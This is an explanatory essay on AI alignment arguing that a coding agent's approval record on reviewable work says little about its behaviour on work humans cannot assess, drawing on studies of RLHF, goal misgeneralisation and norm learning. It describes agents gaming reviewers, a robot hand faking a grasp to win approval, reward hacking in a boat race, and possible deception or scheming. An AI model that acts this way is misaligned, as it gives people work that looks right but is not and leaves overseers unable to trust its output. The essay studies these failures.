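# How learned norm-following and human preferences come apart when AI agents exceed human assessment

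## The problem and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. In much of its practical work, people rate what a system does as good or bad, and developers adjust the system until it does more of what was rated good. This works well where people can tell good work from bad. Once a system can do things that people cannot judge, it is not obvious what its good ratings imply about that work, because they all come from work people could judge.

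Take a coding agent, an AI system that writes changes to software on its own. Each change, or patch, goes to a human engineer who approves or rejects it, and the developers train the agent on her verdicts. After some months she approves nearly everything. At least three rules would explain that record:

- The client rule: write patches that do what the client wants.
- The reviewer rule: write patches the reviewer will approve.
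- The practice rule: do what good engineers usually do.

Suppose the client runs a web shop whose invoices are wrong whenever a customer returns part of an order. The fault is in one function and can be fixed in a dozen lines. The engineer reviews the fix by reading the lines, running the tests and trying a return by hand. Under the client rule, the agent writes the patch that corrects the invoices. Under the reviewer rule, it writes the same patch because this engineer would reject any other. Under the practice rule, it again writes that patch because a good engineer would send a small fix with a test attached. Since all three rules lead to the same patch, no one could work out which rule the agent had learned by looking at more patches of this kind.

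Now the client wants the whole payment system rebuilt for ten times the traffic, and the agent returns 60,000 lines overnight. The engineer has two days to review them. She can confirm that the tests pass and read some of the files, but she cannot tell whether two payments arriving in the same millisecond will occasionally charge a customer twice. An agent on the client rule prevents the double charge even if the fix makes the code look odd. For an agent on the reviewer rule, the double charge matters only to the extent that she would notice it. An agent on the practice rule takes the usual precautions, which may not be enough for a design no engineer has built before. The three agents might still write the same patch, but the earlier approvals give no reason to expect it.

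### Training on human feedback

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. In current systems it is usually a large neural network, so "the rule it learned" means how the network behaves, not a sentence stored inside it. A reward is a number that scores a piece of behaviour, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The evaluator is the person, group or model whose judgements are used to train or check the agent, and here it is the engineer.

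The standard way to turn the engineer's judgements into rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the agent's work, often by choosing the better of two attempts. The feedback on a sample x is y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human and ε is random noise. Second, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts these verdicts, so that the engineer doesn't have to grade every attempt herself. If she preferred patch A to patch B, the fitting pushes A's score above B's. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r̂(x) + λ, where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a correction, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting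 model.

This formal picture assumes that some ideal reward function would capture what the human wants. The reward model is fitted to the human's verdicts y, and the policy is trained on predictions of those verdicts, so neither step uses the ideal function. Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the reward model is a proxy for approval. As Casper and colleagues point out, a model can therefore exploit the gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

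Developers also reward coding agents by running tests instead of asking people to judge the work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a range of tasks, from those that can be checked exactly, to those that can be checked partly, to open-ended writing, where the only available rewards are often human preferences or learned substitutes for them. Errors in the reward matter more as training relies more on the learned substitutes. Tests are also a proxy, because they cover only the failures somebody thought of.

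### Norms, judgements and preferences

The three rules in the example correspond to norms, judgements and human preferences, which people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members may, must or must not do, usually backed by approval or sanction. Two examples are that every patch comes with a test and that nobody edits a module they were not asked to touch. A judgement is one evaluator's verdict on one case, given the evidence available. Human preferences are what the people concerned would choose if they understood the outcome.

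In the ICML talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argues that human societies align people's behaviour with classifications of what is acceptable, which they reach through formal and informal social processes, rather than giving people the same innate preferences. Norms therefore belong to groups, and a norm can differ from what any single member wants or what a single reviewer approves. The payment system could satisfy every norm of the trade and win the engineer's approval, yet still charge people twice.

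The definition of preferences is demanding. The client has probably never thought about payments that arrive in the same millisecond, and the shop's customers may want things the client does not. Still, a weaker standard would be hard to defend, because a client whose system double-charges customers has not received what they wanted, even if they were pleased on delivery.

### What a reviewer can check

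A situation is assessable if the evaluator can tell good behaviour from bad with the time and tools available. The same patch can therefore be assessable for a team with a month but not for one engineer with two days.

Human assessment can become less reliable as code gets more complex, even when the code is well within human ability. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change and to accept or reject a proposed revision to it, which was sometimes correct and sometimes not. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, while the label had no statistically supported effect.

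Data from real projects show a similar pattern. In *Who Finishes the Job*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked pull requests (patches submitted for inclusion in a project) after popular open-source projects had accepted them. Over a shared period, 3.68% of the AI agents' pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). These rates are weak evidence about current models because the agents date from the first half of 2025. It is more likely to remain true that accepted code can still be wrong, and that a count of fixes includes only the faults somebody found. The paper also cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so many entries in a real approval record may not be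 human judgements.

Reviewers know some of this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if some uncertainty remained, against 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, they also relied less on test coverage, and 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, against 28.5% for human-written code. These figures are self-reported. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites other studies in which people judged code by its readability, its plausibility or its passing tests instead of its correctness. Reasoning through the critical cases also protects the client only as long as the reviewer can identify those cases.

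### Hard to produce and hard to assess

The limit of human assessment can lie beyond the point where an agent becomes better than humans at the task. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments mechanically. Nobody could read it through in a reasonable time, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

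The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what the communities had to establish: that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Machines can do nearly all of this, but judging whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis takes human understanding. That statement is short, and experts had already vetted it. Trusting the 17 million lines therefore requires trusting only the checkers and a statement that a person can read. The web shop has no comparable statement of "a payment system the client would want".

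Work can also be harder to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei contrasts sudoku, which is slow to solve and quick to check, with claims such as the benefits of a new diet. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. An agent can therefore produce work that its reviewer can't assess without being cleverer than the reviewer. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, as when a programming problem comes with test cases that cover it well. His claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly seems too generous, because a layperson can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

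*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "fuzzy" tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard to supervise. All fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria of success, but people can still judge some of them well. For example, they reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. A reviewer's random mistakes tend to average out over many verdicts, but the agent learns the mistakes that lean one way.

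### Incompetence and the wrong goal

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets. A coding agent faces one when it moves from writing a dozen lines of invoice code to building an entire payment system. Agents can fail in two ways after such a shift. The coding agent might lack the skill for the task and produce something that crashes, or it might produce a polished system that serves some end other than the client's.

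The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation if the training feedback was correct. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this by behaviour alone, without requiring that the agent represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. In the new setting, the agent must be capable of the intended task, meaning roughly that a little further tuning would get it to perform well. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. A simpler failure occurs when the feedback is wrong, as when the engineer approves double-charging patches during training and the agent learns from her mistakes. The coding agent is exposed to both failures.

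The remedies differ too. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions make it less likely to blunder, but if the scoring is biased, they can also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests for a similar reason that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that breaks down.

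*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that the two failures can be hard to tell apart, because pursuing the wrong goal often looks like a lack of ability. If the payment system double-charges, the agent may have been unable to find the fault, or its training may never have given it a reason to look. An investigator could point out the fault and see whether the agent fixes it readily, but only if someone already knows about the fault.

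### What a good record is evidence of

The central claim is that an AI agent's agreement with human judgement at human-level competence is weak evidence about how it will behave in situations humans can't assess. Evidence is weak in this sense when two competing hypotheses predict it about equally well. Suppose each patch wins approval with probability a under the client rule and b under the reviewer rule, independently of the others. After n approvals in a row, the odds of the client rule against the reviewer rule are the starting odds multiplied by (a/b)ⁿ, so approvals don't change the odds if a and b are equal.

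The chance of approval under the client rule, a, may differ slightly from the chance under the reviewer rule, b, and approvals can then favour the wrong rule. An agent following the client rule will sometimes send a correct patch that looks odd, and the engineer will reject it. If a is 0.97 and b is 0.99 (invented numbers), a hundred straight approvals raise the odds that the agent follows the reviewer rule almost eightfold. The informative cases are those in which the two rules lead to different patches and someone later learns which patch was right.

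The record still rules out an agent that cannot program, or one that openly ignores instructions on ordinary jobs. The claim also does not imply that the agent will behave badly. The agent may well have learned the client rule, and there may be other reasons to think so, such as knowledge of how this kind of training tends to generalise, but those reasons need their own support. Bowkis and colleagues note that if nobody can evaluate an agent's performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well its training carries over to that task.

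The claim does not require the agent to deceive anyone on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. The people giving the feedback saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. Training made this movement more common because it earned approval, which explains the behavior without any plan to fool people. The same process could lead a coding agent to follow the reviewer rule, or produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken conclusions even without "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Deliberate deception is also possible, and would make the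 engineer's approvals even less informative.

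## What an agent acquires when it learns norms

Of the three rules that could explain the coding agent's approvals, the practice rule (do what good engineers usually do) may look like the safest to teach on purpose. Engineers follow their norms in the open, so an agent can see thousands of examples, and developers can check whether it follows the same norms. It is much harder to collect examples of what a client would want from a payment system nobody has built before. Several researchers have therefore proposed that AI systems should learn norms. Whether this helps depends on what an agent has learned when it behaves as a norm requires, and experimental results on this differ.

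### Learning what not to do

Rohin Shah, first author on the goal misgeneralisation paper discussed above, divides learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on the first. He thinks the second needs the attention, because catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. Children learn many norms of this kind, such as not littering and not taking other people's things. Shah hopes AI systems could also infer and follow such norms.

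Following norms would not by itself give a system human values, and Shah doesn't claim that it would. People would still decide where the future goes, and would use AI systems as tools to make better decisions and technology. As long as no system makes a mistake bad enough to end this process, people can take their time over harder problems, including working out what their values are.

Shah argues that learning norms is easier than ambitious value learning, which means inferring human values well enough for a system to pursue them without supervision. People don't fully know their own values, but they learn their society's norms fairly well, so learning norms is at least possible. There are also many known norms to test current systems on. He does not compare its difficulty with that of other approaches, such as corrigibility, which means building systems that let people correct them.

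He suggests two ways to start. An agent could infer norms from the state of the world. For example, if the carpet in a busy house is clean, people probably avoid crossing it in muddy shoes. The agent could also practise "ad hoc teamwork", joining a group without prior coordination and working out how its members behave.

"What not to do" is harder to define than it sounds, because doing nothing can also be wrong and prohibitions have exceptions. A robot that stands still in a doorway blocks everyone's way, and a rule against entering homes uninvited gives the wrong answer when the house is on fire. Good test results are also limited evidence. Developers can easily test an agent on known norms because they already know the right answers, so the results again cover only situations that people can assess.

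### Contracts that leave things out

Shah's proposal draws on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares designing a reward function with writing a contract. A complete contingent contract would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't think of everything, thinking and drafting cost money, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties sometimes prefer to leave a question open until they know more. A contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop.

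Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, but it circled a group of targets to collect points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They think designers should expect gaps and ask what will fill them.

Their main example is a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, because there was no vase when she was hired. When a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it over. The contract has the same gap as the reward function, but the worker also lives in a society. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, face criticism or feel ashamed. Lawyers call the obligation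 to avoid the vase an implied term, and courts and customs supply such terms wherever a contract has a gap.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function. They argue that an aligned robot must be able to predict, as the worker can, how the people around it would judge a new case. This takes much more than a list of prohibitions. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, for example, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will hurt their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Shah makes a separate claim, that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe.

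According to the economics of contracts, rewarding only part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. It can therefore be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, which for the coding agent is passing the tests.

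The worker's detour also has several possible explanations. She may be avoiding the bill, she may walk around obstacles out of habit, or she may realise that somebody wants the vase intact. Her employer can't tell which explanation is right by watching her cross the room.

### Norms and preferences as targets

Reinforcement learning usually turns a preference into a reward, and the agent seeks the highest total. By contrast, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, define a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied or 1 if it broke the norm. Many histories score 0, and the norm doesn't rank them. For example, "Attach a test to every patch" permits many different patches, so the agent needs another goal to choose among them.

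A norm is therefore a constraint, and once the agent complies there is nothing left to maximise. This may be a safety advantage, because an agent can't push compliance to a strange extreme as the boat did with its score. It also creates a practical problem, because current AI methods mostly optimise and, as Shah concedes, it isn't obvious how to express norm-following as an optimisation problem.

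Because norms belong to groups, an agent that learns a norm knows what the group has settled on, without having to collect and combine each member's preferences. A driver, for example, may not care whether traffic keeps left or right, but she needs to know which side everyone else uses.

The fullest case for norms as the target comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise a cluster of four assumptions that they call "preferentist":

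- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are.
- Aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

The assumption about how people act matters most for learning. Many methods assume that a person picks option c with probability P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero the choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. All mistakes in this model are random, but real people make systematic ones, such as misjudging small probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple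 explanations of behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get what they like least.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often have no settled ranking between two things they care about, and change their minds over time and across contexts. An AI system told to satisfy someone's preferences would then have no fixed target. They propose that each system should instead meet the normative standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) is a later contribution to this agreement-based approach.

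These arguments are strongest against treating ratings, or one fixed reward function, as everything someone wants. They are weaker against human preferences as defined earlier. A good standard for payment engineers would forbid charging customers twice, and the obvious reason is that the customers would object if they knew.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that current training methods don't clearly distinguish norms from preferences. When the engineer approves a patch, she may mean only that it meets the project's standards, but training treats her approval as an all-things-considered preference. Developers may therefore already be teaching norms without intending to. Either way, identifying the right target doesn't determine what the agent learns from the examples.

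### Inferring rules by watching others

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied an agent that infers norms from what others do. They adapted Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents, into a small farming world. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which regrow faster where more are left. A river slowly fills with dirt, which slows regrowth, so agents have to clean it. Agents have roles, such as farmer and cleaner, and marked territories that have no physical effect.

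Three experienced agents followed five norms: two prohibitions and three obligations. One prohibition barred agents from walking onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. One obligation required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty. The learner started with 68 possible norms, generated by varying conditions and numerical thresholds, and gave each a low probability.

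Its learning rule was an approximation to Bayesian inference. The learner assumed that the others were pursuing their own rewards while obeying some shared norms. Whenever another agent acted, the learner worked out by planning how likely that action would be if a given norm held, and multiplied its belief in the norm accordingly:

P_new(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) · P_old(ν)

Here π is the probability of the observed action a, given the history h, the current state s and the norm ν. An agent that walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory passes up reward, which is evidence that a rule forbids taking them.

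The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from sanctions without such planning needed millions. When the experienced agents followed the norms, the group collected more reward and fewer fields dried out than when no agent followed any.

However, the learner also came to believe in many norms that nobody practised. By the end of an episode with all five norms in force, it had assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to an average of 83% of them. Only 32% of the norms it believed in at that level were real, or roughly two false norms for every true one. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through the episode, so further observation added true norms but even more false ones.

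Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, since a rule about a river that is 40% dirty overlaps with one about a river that is 30% dirty. The learner inferred others from patterns that no norm had caused. It concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty because it never saw anyone do so, but the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Similarly, if every accepted patch in a project happened to be short, a coding agent might learn that long patches are forbidden, and the record would contain no counterexample.

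The learner also tended to make the opposite mistake, inferring that a norm didn't exist when it was merely hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4.

In another experiment, new agents without any norms replaced old ones. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. This is only weak support for Shah's emphasis on what not to do, because the obligations applied only to certain roles, so newcomers had fewer agents to learn them from. When three learners started without norms, they converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

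Two features of this design matter for current AI systems. First, the learner's beliefs were a list of explicit rules, so the researchers could see which were false, whereas a neural network trained on approvals provides no such list. Second, the researchers built in the motive to comply by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it broke a norm it believed in. They remark that designers can often make machines want to comply. That is true of an agent that plans with an explicit penalty, but developers who train a network on human verdicts have to hope that it acquires the motive along with the behaviour.

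Developers can also teach an agent norms by using stories or other text as examples of acceptable behaviour. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) objects that such text may contain outdated norms. Children's stories from 20 or even 10 years ago, for example, may reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion. An agent trained on them could learn norms that the group once held but has since dropped.

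### Learning from punishment

Many people learn a norm by breaking it and suffering the consequences. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) let a population of 12 neural-network agents learn this way, with eight playing in each episode. The agents gathered berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous. It took effect 100 steps after an agent ate it and reduced the value of the agent's later berries to one point each. This delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the loss.

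The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. Any agent could fire a "punishing beam" that took 35 points from its target. The punisher normally lost 20 points for firing, but gained 15 if it hit a marked agent. The third condition added an identical taboo on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

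The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the taboo, because the punishment came soon after the mistake. Adding a second, pointless taboo helped further. In the middle of training, groups with both taboos collected more reward than groups with only the useful one, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The advantage was statistically significant in three of ten stretches of training, and in two after correction for multiple comparisons.

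Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents acquire the skills. Agents first stop punishing the innocent, then get better at punishing marked offenders. They learn to avoid taboo berries last, because only then is breaking a taboo reliably punished. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo was broken, so a second taboo gives agents more practice and they get better at enforcing the useful one sooner. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not significant in the populations with both taboos.

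The researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one berry. Agents trained with both taboos avoided the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one, although nobody was there to punish them. The avoidance must have come mainly from punishment during training, because agents in the first condition, which were poisoned but not punished, had not learned to avoid the poisonous berry. An observer who saw only the test with the poisonous berry could easily conclude that the agents had learned to protect their health. The study doesn't show how a group could find out which rules are worth enforcing, because the experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing violations.

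### When the caregiver leaves

The agents in the empty room were no longer learning, but an agent that keeps learning after the sanctions stop may lose the norm altogether. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) demonstrated this in *Value Internalization* with an agent on a five-by-five grid. A simulated caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square, and the agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. From then on, the agent could only lose points by moving, and its performance rapidly dropped to zero.

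They then gave the agent an internal model of social reward, a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while she was present. Once she left, the agent was trained on the predictions instead:

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

R_e is the environment's reward, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal model's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she leaves. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left, as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

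The internal model also helped with harder tasks. Agents that had trained with one obstacle moved to grids with five, where they practised using only the rewards the model predicted. They did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In a two-player version, the agent had to move a boulder so that another player could reach its goal, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when the player got there. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

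This is encouraging because the agent kept behaving well without supervision, even on grids where it had received no feedback. The internal model serves much the same purpose as the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the caregiver could have judged the harder grids too, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of case where the coding agent raises concern.

The result also depended on an accurate internal model. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the goal less and less often. It had found loops that the model scored highly but that went nowhere near the green square. More feedback would fix this on a small grid, but it is less clear what would fix it for work on which nobody can give reliable feedback.

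Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out a subtler mistake, which is for the caregiver to praise the agent at the moment it moves the boulder, though that timing might seem more natural. A simple learner would then take moving boulders as the goal, when the caregiver meant it as a way to help the other player. Even if the praise were correct every time, the learner could not tell from it what the behaviour was for.

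### Following the wrong partner

An agent can also acquire a norm by copying someone who follows it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent called MEDAL-ADR that learned this way in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It had to visit a set of coloured spheres in an order that changed at random between episodes. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake, and its observations included its past rewards.

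Finding the order by trial and error was inefficient, so the world sometimes contained an expert, a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert disappeared at random moments. The agent received no reward for following it, although it was also trained, as a secondary objective, to predict the expert's relative position. The agent learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone. After training, it typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try.

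Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with other partners, and these did not disappear. One, an "anti-expert," always went to a wrong sphere next. An agent trying to visit the spheres in the correct order would follow the anti-expert briefly, notice the negative reward and start exploring. This agent kept following and collected one penalty after another. Over 100 test runs, it scored far below a random policy. Doing nothing would also have been better, since idle or random agents usually score 0 or 1.

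The agent kept its skills, steering competently through the obstacles the whole way. An agent that had lost them would look more like this one did when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down and it got stuck in one place. It also had the information it needed, since the penalties were in its observations. But in training it had only been paired with partners who visited the spheres in the correct order. Following a partner always meant following that order, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do when a partner led it into repeated penalties.

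The agent was not designed to fail, unlike the agents in many demonstrations of this kind. The researchers who built it suggest training it with a wider range of partners so it learns whom to copy. That is sensible when developers can anticipate the bad partners and know the correct order themselves. A coding agent has a similar problem with the practice rule. If good engineers were always right about the jobs in its training data, it never had to learn what to do when their usual precautions aren't enough.

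### Values and surface features

Language models might be expected to do better than grid agents and sphere-chasers, which know nothing about people, because they have read so much about human values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do by first tying a value to a surface feature and then separating the two. In one example, someone keeps choosing doctors who explain the treatment options at length, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that this person wants a say in their treatment, or that they like family doctors.

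In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user between two AI tools. The user always picks the tool with one value and one surface feature, such as harm avoidance and formal language, over the tool with another value and the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language. The model then predicts a new choice with the surface features swapped, so that the harm-avoiding tool is informal and the just one is formal. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of cases in which the model predicts that the user will choose the tool with the same value as before.

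The values came from established lists in ethics and psychology. In validation studies, participants agreed that the surface features were shallow compared with the values, and they could tell which option expressed which value. Each model answered about 12,000 questions.

The average rate was 0.30, and all nine models scored below the 0.5 that guessing would give. The table shows rates from a follow-up experiment, and the original prompt again averaged 0.30 there. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and explicitly telling them to generalise from the value.

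| Model | Original prompt | Told to use the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

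Larger models did no better overall. In three of five comparisons within a family, the smaller model had the higher rate, and the differences averaged 0.07. Reasoning step by step lowered the average rate to 0.25, apparently because the models' written reasoning was often about the surface features. Telling the models to use the value raised the average only to 0.33.

The number of examples made almost no difference to the rate, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. As with the coding agent's approvals, examples that fit both explanations equally well can't be evidence for one over the other. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model tends to adopt without such evidence.

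For that reason, a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the models are wrong. A user who always chose formal, harm-avoiding tools may care about the formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one. They also don't report a human score for the same task. In the closest validation study, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well when told which values were at stake, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the choices.

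The test used models from 2024 and early 2025 and gave them examples in a prompt instead of training them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would go wrong. But they show that a model can have a lot of information about human values and still extend the surface pattern.

### Pattern, sanction and purpose

An agent that includes a test with every patch might have learned the norm's outward pattern, in which case it writes a test that resembles those in other patches. It might instead have learned to avoid the sanction, in which case it writes whatever test keeps the reviewer from rejecting the patch. Or it might have learned the norm's purpose, in which case it writes the test most likely to expose a fault. For the invoice fix, the agent would write the same few lines in all three cases, returning part of an order and checking the total.

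Pattern, sanction and purpose correspond roughly to the practice, reviewer and client rules, and they diverge in the same way on the payment system. Only an agent that has learned the purpose has a reason to look for a test that exposes the double charge, and it may still fail to find one.

The experimenters could tell such things apart because they broke a link that had held throughout training. They replaced the expert with an anti-expert, took the caregiver away, or swapped the surface features, and they knew what the right behaviour would be afterwards. The engineer could try something similar by telling the agent that nobody will review a certain module, and then reading that module line by line. She would learn a good deal about how the agent behaves in modules small enough for her to read, but not whether the tests for the other 60,000 lines cover the faults she hasn't thought of.

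## Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

The difficulty of telling pattern, sanction and purpose apart is one case of a general problem that arises whenever developers choose a system by its score on a limited set of situations. Researchers have defined this problem formally, produced it in small simulated environments, and more recently begun to work out which of the possible goals an agent learns.

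### Equal scores, different behaviour

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a learning system's parameters, the adjustable numbers written θ. Each setting of θ gives a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, which for an agent are its observations and actions. Training picks a setting by its score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data. Two settings θ₁ and θ₂ can both score well on D_train and still behave differently on D_test, the situations the system meets later. The score then gives no reason to pick one over the other. Which one training picks depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from.

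In one example, Alice's assistant books her flights by giving weights to cost, stops and flying at night, which it learns from her past choices. Twice she chose a non-stop night flight. The first cost 7, and the alternatives, at 4 and 8, each had a stop. The second cost 8, and the alternatives, at 5 and 7, also had a stop each. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for night. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict both choices equally well, because the penalty for a stop outweighs the other differences in every comparison. An assistant with those weights acts as if Alice enjoys paying more and flying at night, and on the test list it books the flight she would like least.

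Alice made no mistake in either choice, so better feedback on those two lists would not have helped. The same ambiguity between goals underlies the theorem about honest reporting in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

### Two definitions

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, given earlier, depends on whether a little tuning would get the agent to do the intended task and whether its behaviour fits some other goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, starts instead with whether the behaviour looks goal-directed at all.

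They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Either an "agent" produced it while pursuing some reward function R, or a "device" d produced it by following a fixed rule that aims at nothing:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new situations is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its trajectories. In other words, the policy does badly, and pursuing a different goal explains its behaviour better than just following a routine.

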